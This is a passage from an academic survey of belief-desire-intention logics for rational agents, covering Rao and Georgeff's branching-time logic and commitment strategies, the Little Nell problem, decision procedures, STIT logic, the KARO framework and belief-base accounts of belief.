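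So optional(◇treated) means that Ann could get treatment at some point, and inevitable(◇treated) means that she will get it whatever anyone does.

BEL φ, GOAL φ and INTEND φ follow the usual truth rule for modal operators, each with its own accessibility relation, which may change from one moment to the next. The logic of belief is KD45, while goals and intentions only have to be consistent and closed under their own implications. Ordinary desires may conflict, so GOAL covers only mutually consistent desires that the agent has chosen. Meyer and colleagues note that a later version replaces GOAL with an operator for desire.

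Logical omniscience extends to all three attitudes, so an agent intends every logical truth. Rao and Georgeff mention a weaker semantics that would partly remove this effect, but they keep the usual one.

### Choosing by cutting branches

An agent in this logic chooses by cutting branches off the trees it considers possible. A subworld of a tree is a smaller tree made from some of its paths, with the same facts, events and agent's attitudes at each moment that remains. Rao and Georgeff require every belief-accessible world to have a subworld among the goal-accessible worlds, a condition they call strong realism. Here are one of Ann's belief-accessible worlds and its goal-accessible subworld.

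```
Belief world b                       Goal world g, a subworld of b

         phone --- treatment                  phone --- treatment
       /                                    /
now ---                              now ---
       \
         wait ---- no treatment
```

Suppose that optional(◇treated) is true in all of Ann's goal worlds, and take any world b that she considers possible. By strong realism, b has a subworld g among her goal worlds. Some path in g leads to treatment. That path is also in b, because g contains only paths from b, so optional(◇treated) is true in b as well. The same argument works for every world she considers possible, so she believes that treatment is an option. In symbols:

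GOAL(optional(◇treated)) → BEL(optional(◇treated))

The argument does not work for claims that something is inevitable. Ann has removed from g the branch on which she waits, so treatment is inevitable in g but not in b. She can therefore have the goal that treatment be inevitable while believing that it is only one possibility. Rao and Georgeff therefore restrict the general principle, GOAL(α) → BEL(α), to what they call O-formulas. Roughly, these are formulas in which nothing is said to be inevitable, except inside a belief, goal or intention.

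Plain statements about the present are O-formulas too, so an agent can have the goal that a door is open now only if it believes the door is open now. A robot that wants to open a closed door must instead have a goal about the future, such as inevitable(◇open).

Intentions narrow the trees further. Every goal world must have a subworld among the intention worlds, so if the agent intends an option, it also has that option as a goal and, by the previous principle, believes that option is open. The agent starts with the futures it considers open, keeps those it wants, and commits to some of these.

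### Three kinds of realism

The table compares strong realism with Cohen and Levesque's condition and Sadek's weaker one. It follows the terminology of Rao and Georgeff, who reserve "strong realism" for their own condition and call Cohen and Levesque's "realism". Meyer and colleagues apply the word "strong" to both.

| System | Condition on the worlds | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Strong realism (Rao and Georgeff) | Every belief world has a subworld among the goal worlds | GOAL α → BEL α, for O-formulas α |
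| Realism (Cohen and Levesque) | Every goal world is a belief world | BEL φ → GOAL φ |
| Weak realism (Sadek) | At least one world is both a goal world and a belief world | GOAL φ → ¬BEL ¬φ |

The formulas for realism and strong realism run in opposite directions because agents choose differently in the two logics. Each of Cohen and Levesque's worlds is a single course of events, so an agent can choose only by discarding whole worlds. Its beliefs are true in every world it keeps, so they are also goals. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent chooses by removing branches within a world. Every branch that remains was there before, so any option among its goals is also among its beliefs.

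The two formulas conflict less than they seem to. Cohen and Levesque's language cannot express an option, and Meyer and colleagues suggest that the two logics treat both goals and beliefs differently because they treat time differently. Cohen and Levesque's future branches only in the agent's mind, as a set of histories the agent has not ruled out, while in Rao and Georgeff's logic time itself also branches.

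Strong realism also gives a different answer to the dentist problem. Ann believes that treatment always hurts, so in every tree she considers possible, pain accompanies treatment on every path. Each of these trees has a subworld among her goal worlds, and treatment hurts there too. But strong realism also allows goal worlds that don't come from any tree she considers possible, so she may have one in which treatment is painless. Treatment is then inevitable in all her goal worlds but pain is not, so she has the goal of treatment without the goal of pain. This holds even if she always believes that treatment hurts, the case that Cohen and Levesque's definition gets wrong. She can still use the belief when she plans, for example by taking a painkiller.

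The solution depends on the additional world, not on branching time. If every goal world had to be a subworld of some belief world, anything Ann believed to be inevitable would be inevitable in all her goal worlds, and she would again have the goal of pain. Rao and Georgeff prove only that an agent can have the goal of treatment without the goal of pain. Another agent with the same beliefs might have no painless goal world and so have pain as a goal. Their logic does not explain why a patient should be like Ann rather than this other agent. As under weak realism, Ann can also have the goal of treatment without the goal of phoning, even if she believes phoning is necessary, because the additional world may be one in which she is treated without phoning.

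Rao and Georgeff themselves saw a different shortcoming, concerning Bratman's asymmetry thesis. According to this thesis, it is irrational to intend to do something while believing that one will not do it, but it can be rational to intend it without believing that one will. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, conclude that strong realism solves all the side-effect problems but captures only a weak form of the thesis. For example, Ann can intend that her treatment be inevitable without believing that it is, as the thesis allows, but she cannot intend to have an option without believing that she has it. Cohen and Levesque's logic captures some aspects of the thesis faithfully but leaves some side-effect problems unsolved. The same paper combines ideas from both approaches, in linear and in branching time.

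### From intentions to actions

Several other axioms connect the attitudes with one another and with action. An agent believes that it has the goals and intentions it has. It also believes that it has done a basic action when it has just done one, although it may be wrong about whether the action succeeded. An intention to perform a basic action next leads to the action:

INTEND(does(e)) → does(e)

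Here does(e) means that e comes next on every path, whether or not it succeeds. Meyer and colleagues find this axiom rather strict, since it might also be reasonable to postpone the action. The axiom also has no effect until the agent has settled on one action. For an agent that still has several options, Rao and Georgeff suggest treating deliberation as another action it can choose, or letting the agent pick one of its intended actions arbitrarily.

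The last of these axioms rules out endless deferral:

INTEND φ → inevitable(◇¬INTEND φ)

Under this axiom, an agent eventually gives up every intention, whether or not it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff recognise that this includes intentions to maintain something, such as keeping a room warm, and suggest limiting the axiom to actions if this is a problem. But the axiom must be restricted anyway, because it would contradict the rest of the logic if it applied to every φ. Every agent in this logic always intends every logical truth, so it can never give up the intention that it will either rain or not rain.

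### Commitment strategies

These axioms do not specify what may lead an agent to drop an intention. Rao and Georgeff define three commitment strategies that do, all for intentions of the form INTEND(inevitable(◇φ)), the intention that φ will eventually come true on every path. The table abbreviates this formula as Iφ.

| Strategy | Axiom | The agent keeps the intention until |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Iφ → inevitable(Iφ U BEL φ) | it believes φ |
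| Single-minded | Iφ → inevitable(Iφ U (BEL φ ∨ ¬BEL(optional(◇φ)))) | it believes φ, or no longer believes that φ is an option |
| Open-minded | Iφ → inevitable(Iφ U (BEL φ ∨ ¬GOAL(optional(◇φ)))) | it believes φ, or no longer has φ as an optional goal |

A single-minded robot that intends to deliver a parcel may give up if it no longer thinks it can reach the address. An open-minded robot may also give up if it abandons the goal because the sender cancels the order. Rao and Georgeff find a mixed strategy particularly interesting: an agent can be open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. Such a robot might decide to deliver a different parcel, but it would not reconsider its chosen route while it still thought the route possible.

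According to Rao and Georgeff, a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true corresponds to an agent with Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals. The match is not quite exact, because a single-minded agent may give up as soon as it stops believing that success is possible, whereas an agent with a persistent goal must first come to believe that success is impossible. An agent that is unsure whether it can succeed could therefore give up if it is single-minded, but not if its goal is persistent.

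Combined with strong realism, blind commitment prevents an agent from learning that it has failed. If φ is a simple fact such as "the parcel is delivered", an agent that intends φ on every path also intends it on at least one. It therefore has φ as an optional goal and, by strong realism, believes that φ is an option. A blindly committed robot must keep its intention until it believes that it has delivered the parcel. Until then, it must also keep believing that it can deliver the parcel, even if the parcel has burned.

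### Why a blindly committed agent comes to believe it has succeeded

Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe, on every path, that it has achieved what it intends:

Iφ → inevitable(◇BEL φ)

The proof depends on the meaning of U, "until". In everyday English, "she waited until he came" implies that he came. Rao and Georgeff use a weak "until", which has no such implication. They define ψ U χ as true on a path if χ becomes true at some moment and ψ is true at every moment before then, or if ψ stays true for ever.

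1. Suppose that Iφ is true now. By the axiom of blind commitment, Iφ U BEL φ is true on every path from this moment.
2. Take any of these paths. By the definition of "until", either the agent believes φ at some moment on it, or the agent keeps the intention for ever.
3. By the axiom against endless deferral, the agent gives up the intention at some moment on every path, so it does not keep it for ever on this one.
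4. The agent therefore believes φ at some moment on this path. Since the argument works for any path, inevitable(◇BEL φ) is true now.

Without the axiom against endless deferral, the third step fails. A robot could always intend to deliver its parcel and never believe that it has. It would satisfy the axiom of blind commitment, because a weak "until" allows the intention to last forever, but the conclusion would be false. With an ordinary, strong "until", the proof would not need the extra axiom, but the axiom of blind commitment would already contain the conclusion, since it would require every such agent to end up believing φ.

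The other two strategies need an additional premise. A single-minded agent comes to believe it has succeeded if, on every path, it keeps believing that φ is an option until it believes φ. For an open-minded agent, φ must remain an optional goal until then. In both cases the premise rules out the extra condition under which the strategy lets the agent drop its intention, and the rest of the proof is the same.

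### What it takes to succeed

The theorem concerns what the agent will believe, so it applies even to the robot whose parcel has burned. If that robot keeps all the axioms, it will eventually believe that it has delivered the parcel. To get from belief to success, Rao and Georgeff add an axiom of true beliefs, BEL φ → φ, and call an agent that satisfies it competent. If a competent agent follows any of the three strategies and the premise for that strategy holds, φ will inevitably come true. They admit that few real agents could satisfy the axiom in full, because it covers beliefs about the future. A narrower version, limited to beliefs about the present or about basic actions, gives a similar result.

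However, if the parcel has burned, the axiom implies that no robot could be blindly committed to delivering it, have true beliefs and also satisfy the other axioms. The theorem therefore guarantees success partly by excluding the agents who would fail, as in Singh's example of Helmut Kohl on Mount Everest.

Rao and Georgeff raise a related objection to their own results. The proofs never use the axiom that leads from intention to action, so the conclusion holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. And the extra premises for single-minded and open-minded agents have to be true in the real world, where the agent cannot enforce them.

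They therefore prove another theorem, about a single-minded agent that does only what it intends. This agent intends some basic action at every moment. It also preserves its beliefs, in that if it believes beforehand that φ can still come about after the action, it still believes this once it has acted. Such an agent will inevitably come to believe φ, and if it is competent, φ will come true. This is closer to an explanation of how agents succeed, because the agent now has to act. But it assumes that nothing unexpected happens, which again is not up to the agent. An action may also fail, and no axiom limits how often. If Ann's dentist never answers the phone, her intention to call guarantees only that she will try. The theorem rules out failure by assuming that the agent's beliefs survive each attempt and are true in the end.

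### Little Nell

An agent that expects to succeed may seem to have a reason to stop trying. Drew McDermott raised this problem in 1982, and Thomason (2016) retells it in *The Little Nell Problem*. Little Nell is tied to the railway tracks, and a train is coming. Dudley Doright believes he has time to save her and intends to do so. Since he is confident that he does what he intends, he comes to believe that she will be saved. He then sees no point in intending something that will happen anyway, so he drops the intention, and the train hits her.

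The rule that misleads Dudley sometimes gives the right result. Thomason describes Alex, who intends to buy beer for the weekend but rightly drops that intention when a friend promises to bring some. A solution must therefore allow Alex, but not Dudley, to stay at home.

Meyer and colleagues argue that branching time solves the problem. Dudley believes that there is a path on which he saves Nell, but this belief is compatible with other paths on which she dies, so it gives him no reason to stop. They express the faulty reasoning as a formula, which they say is not valid:

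Iφ → inevitable(Iφ U BEL(optional(◇φ)))

Here φ means that Nell is safe. But under strong realism the formula is valid when φ is a simple fact, because an agent with the intention already believes that φ is an option, and "Iφ until χ" is true at once if χ is true now. The formula also doesn't require Dudley to give up anything. A better formula for the faulty rule is BEL(optional(◇φ)) → ¬Iφ, under which Dudley must drop the intention whenever he believes that he could succeed. Under strong realism, an agent that followed this rule could never intend any φ that is a simple fact.

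Rao and Georgeff solve the problem somewhat differently. Since an agent in their logic believes every theorem, Dudley believes that he will succeed if he acts only on his intentions and preserves his beliefs. He can also work out that he may fail otherwise. His confidence therefore depends on his continuing to act, so it gives him no reason to give up.

Neither solution needs time to branch. The single-minded strategy protects Nell because Dudley may stop only when he believes that she is safe now or no longer believes that he can save her. He may not stop merely because he believes that she will be safe. Persistent goals have the same feature in linear time, and Thomason gives this as Cohen and Levesque's solution. Branching makes it easier to describe Dudley's state of mind, since he can intend to save Nell and still represent the future in which he goes home.

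The case of Alex shows that the possibility of failure is not enough to justify keeping an intention either. Andrew Haas proposed in 1985 that Dudley's reason for acting is that Nell might die, meaning that she dies in some possible future. Thomason replies that Alex's friend might also forget the beer, yet Alex is still right to drop his plan. If mere possibilities were reasons, people would also have far too many of them. A share price might rise and might fall, so an investor would have a reason to buy and an equal reason to sell.

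Thomason instead returns to the word "unless", which McDermott had used but had not known how to formalise, in the claim that Nell will die unless Dudley saves her. His rule is that an agent should abandon an intention if it believes the goal would be achieved even if it did not act on any plan to achieve it. The rule has to exclude every such plan, not only the current one. If Dudley has two equally good routes to the tracks and gives up the first, he will take the second and Nell will still be saved, but this is no reason for him to stay at home. To apply the rule, he need only consider what he would otherwise do. If he had planned to make breakfast and read a novel, he can check whether Nell would survive a morning spent that way.

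This rule handles both Dudley and Alex, and it seems the better solution. In a time tree, Dudley could begin by looking only at the branches on which he does not try to save Nell. But he would also need to know which of these branches would actually follow, since one of them may contain an unlikely rescue by a stranger. A tree with only the operators "optional" and "inevitable" does not contain this information. The single-minded strategy does not fit Alex either, because under it he must keep his intention to buy beer until he has bought it or no longer thinks he can. An open-minded Alex may drop the intention, but only after dropping the goal of buying beer, and the logic does not specify when he should do that. Thomason's rule also has a gap. If two rescuers each promise to save Nell if the other does not, and each relies on the other's promise, neither goes. Thomason accepts this, because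 common sense gives no clear answer either.

### Deciding what follows from a specification

A designer who writes a specification in a BDI logic needs to know whether it is consistent and what follows from it. The 1991 paper has no general method for checking this, because its language includes first-order logic, which can express "every" and "some", and no algorithm can decide whether any given first-order formula is valid. *Decision procedures for BDI logics* (Rao and Georgeff 1998) gives decision procedures for a family of branching-time BDI logics, along with complete axiom systems, in which every valid formula has a proof.

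The procedures use tableaux. A tableau procedure searches for a model in which a given formula is true by breaking the formula into simpler parts and creating the worlds and moments they require. If every attempt leads to a contradiction, the formula has no model. To check whether a formula is valid, the procedure tests its negation. For example, a designer could check whether a robot that satisfies her axioms could intend to open a door that it believes will never open. If the procedure finds a model, it describes such a robot.

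Rao and Georgeff show that adding belief, desire and intention to the underlying temporal logic does not increase the complexity of deciding it. Even without these additions, the time needed can grow exponentially with the length of the formula for CTL, a simpler relative of CTL*, and doubly exponentially for CTL*.

Much of this difficulty comes from the temporal operators. Dziubiński reports that basic BDI logics for a single agent, without these operators, are PSPACE-complete. A procedure can therefore decide any formula using memory that grows only polynomially with the formula's length, and the decision problem is among the hardest that can be solved within such a limit. Adding axioms that make an agent aware of its own attitudes does not change this result. Adding linear time also keeps the problem within PSPACE, but branching time generally makes it harder. Even without time, according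 to Dziubiński, operators for a group's common belief or mutual intention make the problem at least as hard as any that is solvable in exponential time.

These are worst-case results, so a short specification may still be easy to check. The procedures apply only to formulas. Researchers use model checking and systems such as PRS to study the separate question of whether a particular program satisfies a specification.

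### Choices in place of events

STIT logic, short for "seeing to it that", describes what agents bring about without naming the events involved. At each moment, an agent's choices divide the possible futures into groups, and the agent sees to it that φ if φ is true in every future in the chosen group. Meyer and colleagues describe how Semmling and Wansing added belief, desire and intention to this logic, with deliberately few assumptions. Two intentions cannot directly contradict each other, but three can conflict, since an agent may intend φ, intend that φ implies ψ, and intend that ψ be false. Semmling and Wansing did not study how the attitudes interact with choices. A version called XSTIT, in which a choice takes effect at the next moment, can be used to study doing something knowingly, which means seeing to it that φ and knowing that one does. Because these logics distinguish the choice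 an agent makes from others it could have made, they can express regret. In the definition by Lorini and Schwarzentruber, an agent regrets φ if it desires that φ be false and knows that it could have prevented φ. With two agents, "could have prevented φ" means that φ is true but the other agent's choice did not guarantee it. Meyer and colleagues question this notion of prevention, because it implies that a guard who could have stopped either of two prisoners, each at a different exit, could have stopped both.

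## KARO: ability, opportunity and commitment as actions

KARO (knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities) is a BDI logic built on a logic of action. Bernd van Linder, Wiebe van der Hoek and John-Jules Meyer developed it at Utrecht in the 1990s. Their paper *Formalising Motivational Attitudes of Agents Using the KARO Framework* calls it a "theorist logic", meaning a system for specifying agents and reasoning about them. Unlike the logics of Cohen and Levesque and of Rao and Georgeff, KARO treats making a commitment and giving one up as actions that an agent may be able or unable to perform.

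### Actions and their results

KARO extends dynamic logic, which computer scientists use to reason about programs. Dynamic logic has two operators for each action α:

- [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible way of carrying out α.
- ⟨α⟩φ means that the agent has the opportunity to carry out α, and that φ is true after at least one way of doing so.

[α]φ and ⟨α⟩φ differ most when an action is impossible. If a lock is jammed, [unlock]φ is true for any φ, because there is no outcome in which φ could be false, but ⟨unlock⟩φ is false. Most work on KARO treats actions as deterministic, so each has at most one outcome. ⟨α⟩φ then means that the agent has the opportunity to do α and that doing it will make φ true.

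Larger actions are built like programs. Besides the sequences and tests that Cohen and Levesque also use, there are conditional actions ("if φ then α else β") and repeated actions ("while φ do α"). The other basic operators are these:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Know φ | φ is true in every world the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one |
| Bel φ | φ is true in every world compatible with the agent's beliefs |
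| Des φ | φ is true in every world the agent finds desirable |
| Able α | The agent has the capacity to do α |

Everything an agent knows is true, and the agent believes it. Belief follows KD45. Desires, which van Linder and colleagues call wishes, need not be consistent, but an agent can desire both φ and ¬φ only if no world is desirable to it, and then it desires everything. The logic therefore has no good way to represent an ordinary conflict of desires.

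An agent's abilities include its physical and mental powers and even its moral capacities, while an opportunity depends on the circumstances. Someone with a broken wrist may have the opportunity to turn a key but not the ability, and a jammed lock may remove the opportunity for someone who has the ability.

### A key that fits

An action is a practical possibility for achieving φ if the agent has the opportunity to do it, it would make φ true, and the agent is able to do it. An agent *can* achieve φ by that action if it also knows all this:

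PracPoss(α, φ) ≡ ⟨α⟩φ ∧ Able α

Can(α, φ) ≡ Know PracPoss(α, φ)

Suppose Ann is in a locked storeroom. The key in her pocket fits the lock, but she does not know this. She is able to turn a key and to walk, and her plan would be "unlock; exit", which means unlocking the door with this key and then walking out. Two worlds are compatible with what she knows.

| World | Does the key fit? | Result of "unlock; exit" | Practical possibility of leaving this way? |
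|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (actual) | yes | Ann is outside | yes |
| w2 | no | none, since she cannot unlock the door | no |

In the actual world, PracPoss(unlock; exit, outside) is true but Can(unlock; exit, outside) is false, because Can requires the plan to work in w2 as well. Ann also does not know that the plan would fail, since she has not ruled out w1.

Definitions differ slightly on whether Ann, at w2, is able to carry out a sequence if she has no opportunity for its first step. Under van Linder and colleagues' definition, she is not. In *An Integrated Modal Approach to Rational Agents*, van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer choose to describe "optimistic" agents, who are able to do so. The difference does not affect practical possibility, which also requires the opportunity.

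According to the KARO literature, practical possibility matters mainly when someone ascribes qualities to an agent from the outside, while the agent itself can use only the possibilities it knows about. The caretaker who gave Ann the key can correctly report that she has what she needs to get out. To predict whether she will walk to the door and unlock it, he needs to ask whether Can is true. Both formulas depend on a model in which the theorist has stipulated Ann's abilities and the worlds she cannot tell apart, so practical possibility does not by itself ground the logic in an actual system.

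Can is also true of some plans that an agent would not know how to follow. Suppose that Ann has two keys, knows that exactly one of them fits, and has no way of telling which. Her plan is "if the left key fits, use the left key, otherwise use the right key; then exit". This plan succeeds in every world compatible with her knowledge, so Can is true of it, yet she does not know which key to pick up. The definition permits this because an agent in KARO is able to confirm any formula that is true, even if it does not know that the formula is true. (Trying one key and then the other would be a different plan.)

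### Actions that change the model

In standard dynamic logic, an action leads from one world to another within a single model. Unlocking a door, for instance, leads to a world where the door is unlocked. But when Ann comes to believe that her key fits, her accessibility relation for belief changes, and when she decides to leave, her list of commitments changes. Both are parts of the model, so actions in KARO lead from one model-world pair to another. An ordinary action moves the agent to a new world and keeps the model, while a mental action replaces the model.

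Suppose that w1 and w2 are both compatible with Ann's beliefs, and that the key fits in w1 but not in w2. If she expands her beliefs with "the key fits", w2 is no longer accessible in the new model, so she believes that the key fits. The lock and the key do not change. An agent can also stop believing φ by contracting its beliefs, which makes worlds where φ is false accessible. To revise its beliefs with φ, it first contracts them with ¬φ and then expands them with φ.

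Van der Hoek and colleagues also model what prompts an agent to change its beliefs, which may be an observation, a report from another agent or a default assumption. Observations override reports and defaults. An agent accepts a report only if it trusts the sender on that subject, and it adopts a default only if it has no opinion on the matter. These agents are also entirely honest, because they have the opportunity to communicate something only if they believe it.

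Can is not true, however, until Ann has the necessary knowledge. In van Linder and colleagues' models, an ordinary action can provide it, since each action takes the agent to a new set of worlds that it cannot tell apart. A model can be defined so that, after Ann compares the numbers on the key and the lock, the key fits in every world of the new set. Van der Hoek and colleagues reserve the word "knowledge" for fixed information that an agent is born or designed with, and treat what it observes as "observational belief". Under a literal reading of their definition, Can would still be false after Ann had read both numbers. Defining Can by observational belief would solve this and change little else, because observational beliefs are always true and obey the same laws as knowledge.

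### From desires to possible intentions

Suppose Ann has compared the numbers and now knows that the key fits. KARO uses three more definitions to get from her desire to be outside to something she may commit to.

| Notion | Definition |
|---|---|
| Realisable φ | For some finite sequence of basic actions a₁; …; aₖ, PracPoss(a₁; …; aₖ, φ) is true |
| Goal φ | Des φ ∧ ¬φ ∧ Realisable φ ∧ Chosen φ |
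| Intend(α, φ) | Can(α, φ) ∧ Know Goal φ |

Being outside was realisable even before Ann looked at the numbers, because realisability depends on practical possibility and not on what she knows. Chosen φ means that φ is on a list of formulas the agent has selected. Selecting is another action. An agent has the opportunity to select any formula it desires, but is able to select only formulas that are still false and realisable.

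Van Linder and colleagues use the list to deal with the side-effect problem. Desires are closed under logical consequence, but the list does not have to be. Someone may put dental treatment on it and leave off the pain, even if she thinks the pain is inevitable. In their survey, Meyer and colleagues simplify the definition by omitting the choice. The problem then partly returns, because every logical consequence of a goal is also a goal unless it is already true.

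The list solves the problem but, like strong realism, doesn't explain why a patient should have treatment as a goal and not pain. It also distinguishes between formulas that mean the same, so an agent may have the goal that the door is open and the light is on without having the goal that the light is on and the door is open. Van Linder and colleagues think that treating such formulas alike would not have been very harmful, and suggest that it might even be desirable.

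Goals cannot directly contradict each other, because a goal must be false now, and φ and ¬φ are never both false. But an agent may have both the goal of being in Paris and the goal of being in Rome, since each only has to be realisable separately.

Meyer and colleagues call the last notion in the table a *possible* intention. It covers every action that the agent knows would achieve a known goal. If Ann also knows that she could climb out of the window, then climbing out and using the key are both possible intentions. She chooses between them only when she commits to one. Van Linder and colleagues therefore reverse Cohen and Levesque's title and suggest that "commitments are chosen intentions".

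### Committing and uncommitting

An agent's agenda stores its commitments as a list of actions for each world. Two actions change the agenda, and each has an opportunity, an ability and a result, like any other action.

| Action | Opportunity | Ability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| commit α | The agent possibly intends α for some chosen goal | The agenda is empty | The agent is committed to α |
| uncommit α | The agent is committed to α | The agent does not possibly intend α for any chosen goal | The agent is no longer committed to α |

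Van Linder and colleagues present the condition for committing as a simple form of practical reasoning. If an agent knows that φ is one of its goals and that α is a practical possibility for achieving φ, it has the opportunity to commit itself to α. They start from a pattern described by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in which someone who intends φ, and thinks he will not achieve it unless he does α, therefore intends to do α. In the KARO version, α is a sufficient means rather than a necessary one, and the agent may commit to it but does not have to.

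Once Ann commits to "unlock; exit", this plan is on her agenda in every world she cannot tell apart from the actual one, so she knows she is committed to it. After she unlocks the door, only "exit" remains on the agenda. She is therefore committed to unlocking the door now, and knows that she will be committed to walking out once she has done so. Similarly, if she is committed to "if φ then α else β" and knows φ, she is committed to the branch with α. In the two-key example, Ann is committed to her conditional plan but to neither branch, because she does not know whether its condition is true.

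Suppose that Ann is committed to "unlock; exit" and loses interest. She has the opportunity to uncommit, since nothing outside her prevents it. But she still knows that the plan would get her out, and being outside is still one of her goals, so she is not able to uncommit:

Intend(α, φ) → ¬Able(uncommit α)

Van Linder and colleagues describe this as a moral inability, suited to agents that are loyal and diligent. Once Ann is outside, being outside is no longer a goal, so she may drop the plan if she has no other use for it. She may also drop it if the key breaks. More generally, if an agent is committed to an action but no longer knows that the action is practically possible, it knows that it can uncommit. The rule does not force it to uncommit, but an agent that keeps a useless plan on its agenda is unable to commit to another one.

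### Persistence without an endless future

Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, whether Ann has a persistent goal today depends on when she will drop it. In KARO, whether she is able to drop a commitment depends on her present knowledge, goals and abilities. Meyer and colleagues consider this a more concrete and "more computable" notion of persistence because it does not refer to an infinite future. They have a good point, since a designer can apply the rule at each step without predicting what the agent will do later. The computation may still be large, because a goal must be realisable and the action sequence that realises it can have any finite length.

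An agent may also give up rather easily under this rule. Persistent goals and single-minded commitment both depend on what the agent believes about its chances, but a KARO agent can uncommit once it stops *knowing* that its plan would work. If the light in the storeroom went out and Ann were no longer sure which key she was holding, she could uncommit.

In other cases the rule is too strict. The student who plans to climb the dormitory wall and then sees someone open the door still knows that climbing would get her inside, and being inside is still her goal. She is therefore unable to drop her commitment to climb. Because her agenda is not empty, she is also unable to commit to walking through the door. Cohen and Levesque's escape clause was meant for this kind of case, and KARO has no equivalent.

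The rule also has a loophole that can let Ann abandon a plan she still has a purpose for. Her commitment to "unlock; exit" implies a commitment to "unlock". Unlocking the door does not by itself get her outside, so if being outside is her only chosen goal, she does not possibly intend "unlock" for any goal and is able to uncommit from it. Doing so ends her commitment to the whole plan, because an agent that is not committed to the first step of a plan is not committed to the plan. A stricter rule could close the loophole by making an agent unable to uncommit from α if α begins a longer plan that it possibly intends.

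The definition of selecting causes a related difficulty, because selecting φ adds it to the agent's list only in the actual world. Committing to a plan, by contrast, updates all the worlds the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one, and the worlds it will reach by carrying out the plan. So Ann might choose to be outside without knowing that she has chosen it, and then she couldn't commit to a plan. Or being outside might drop off her list after she unlocked the door, and she could then abandon the plan halfway. The designer has to require separately that agents know their choices and keep them while they act.

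### Axioms and restrictions

Van der Hoek and colleagues report an axiomatisation of the basic part of the framework, which covers the actions and knowledge of several agents. For desires, goals and commitments, van Linder and colleagues prove a list of valid principles, which is less than Rao and Georgeff provide for their propositional logics. A designer can rely on these principles, but if a property does not follow from them, she cannot conclude that it fails. She has to check the models, which are complicated because the agenda contains written-out actions, while the truth of a commitment depends on how those actions would unfold from each world.

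One of several restrictions that keep the models manageable is that an agent has only one commitment at a time. Van Linder and colleagues explain that if it had two, the theory would have to specify whether to carry them out together, in turns or in some order, and what happens if the first action undermines the second. They note that the framework could allow more complicated agents, although some of their results would need re-examination. As it stands, Singh's cafeteria agent would have to commit to a single plan for ordering both coffee and tea, rather than commit to each order separately. Bratman thinks people commit to a rough plan and fill in the details by making further commitments, which an agent in these models cannot do.

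A less obvious effect of assuming that actions have at most one outcome is that an agent can commit only to plans that, at the time of commitment, would succeed if carried out. This is because the agent must know that a plan would work in order to commit to it, and what it knows is true. Someone who jumps for a ledge and misses could not have been committed to reaching it by that jump. Under Bratman's asymmetry thesis, an intention requires far less. An extension of KARO allows actions with several outcomes. It distinguishes choices made by the agent, which it can make to its own advantage, from choices made by the environment, where a plan has to achieve its result whichever outcome occurs.

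Giving up a commitment is also simpler in KARO than in real life, because uncommitting changes only the agent's agenda. John Fox pointed out to van Linder and colleagues that someone who abandons a plan halfway often has to undo what she has already done. If Ann unlocks the storeroom and then decides to stay, for example, she should probably lock it again.

KARO describes what would happen if an agent performed an action, but has no operator for the action the agent performs next. It can express that Ann is committed to unlocking the door, but not that she therefore unlocks it. Van Linder and colleagues suggest adding such an operator and also penalizing agents that do not carry out their commitments. Without the operator, KARO has no counterpart to Rao and Georgeff's axiom that intention leads to action, or to their theorems about when committed agents succeed.

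### Emotions

Meyer later used KARO to define what triggers the four basic emotions in a psychological theory by Oatley and Jenkins. Happiness arises when a plan goes as expected, sadness when it does not, anger when the agent is frustrated at being unable to carry out its plan, and fear when something threatens a state that the agent wants to maintain. In the formula for sadness, an agent carrying out a plan that it intends and is committed to expects ψ to be true after the first part. If it then believes that ψ is false but is still committed to the rest of the plan, it is sad about the rest. This definition fits awkwardly with possible intentions. If actions have only one outcome, the agent knew at the start that its plan would work, so it can be sad in this sense only about a plan that would still succeed. Fear needs an additional notion, because a KARO goal must be false now and so cannot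 be a state to maintain. With Steunebrink and Dastani, Meyer also formalised OCC, a psychological theory of 22 emotions. One result is that an agent who carries out an intended action and achieves its goal has triggers for pride, joy and gratification. Carole Adam and colleagues developed a similar account, in which joy at φ was defined as believing and desiring φ. Meyer and colleagues object that this confuses what triggers an emotion with the experience of it. In Adam's logic an agent is always aware of its emotions, but it may well be unaware that something has triggered one.

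## Beliefs and intentions as stored data that can be revised

KARO stores an agent's chosen goals and its agenda as lists, but represents what the agent knows and believes by sets of possible worlds. Other researchers represent beliefs and intentions as stored items too. An agent described this way can fail to draw a conclusion that follows from its beliefs, and the theory can describe learning a fact or taking on a task as a change to specific stored items.

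### What a set of worlds cannot express

If an attitude is a set of worlds, the theory cannot distinguish two descriptions that are true in the same worlds. A robot that intends to deliver a parcel then also intends to deliver it and either wake the baby or not wake the baby, even if its plan has nothing to do with the baby. The robot also believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, a property called logical omniscience.

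Jago examines two ways of weakening this idealisation while keeping something like possible worlds. In Jaakko Hintikka's proposal, each quantifier in a sentence ("every" or "some") is like a draw from an urn containing all the things the sentence could be about. Normally the contents of the urn never change, but Hintikka also admits models in which they change after d draws. An agent of competence d recognises every valid sentence with up to d nested quantifiers, but may be wrong about sentences with more. But the agent still draws every conclusion that involves no quantifiers, however long the reasoning.

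The second proposal, by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, adds a list of sentences that the agent is aware of. The agent believes a sentence only if it follows from the agent's beliefs in the usual way and is also on the list. The list can contain "p and q" without "q and p", so the proposal distinguishes equivalent sentences. But an agent that believes "p and q" will believe p only if p is on the list too. Jago argues that the list makes the worlds unnecessary. If we have a rule for what belongs on the list, such as including the sentences a program can derive within a given time, we could use that rule to define belief directly.

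According to Jago, an agent believes at least the sentences it has accepted, and at most everything that accepting them commits it to. The accounts that follow differ on how much between these limits counts as belief.

### Sentences, rules and belief bases

In Kurt Konolige's deduction model, developed in the 1980s, an agent has a base set of sentences and a set of inference rules. It believes exactly the sentences it can derive from the base by those rules. The rules need not be complete, so the agent may not believe some logical consequences of its base.

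Emiliano Lorini's 2018 logic of belief bases has one operator for explicit belief and one for implicit belief. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if the sentence is in its base. It implicitly believes whatever is true in every state where all the sentences in its base are true. Implicit belief therefore follows the usual truth rule for possible worlds, but the theorist computes the accessibility relation from the base instead of stipulating it.

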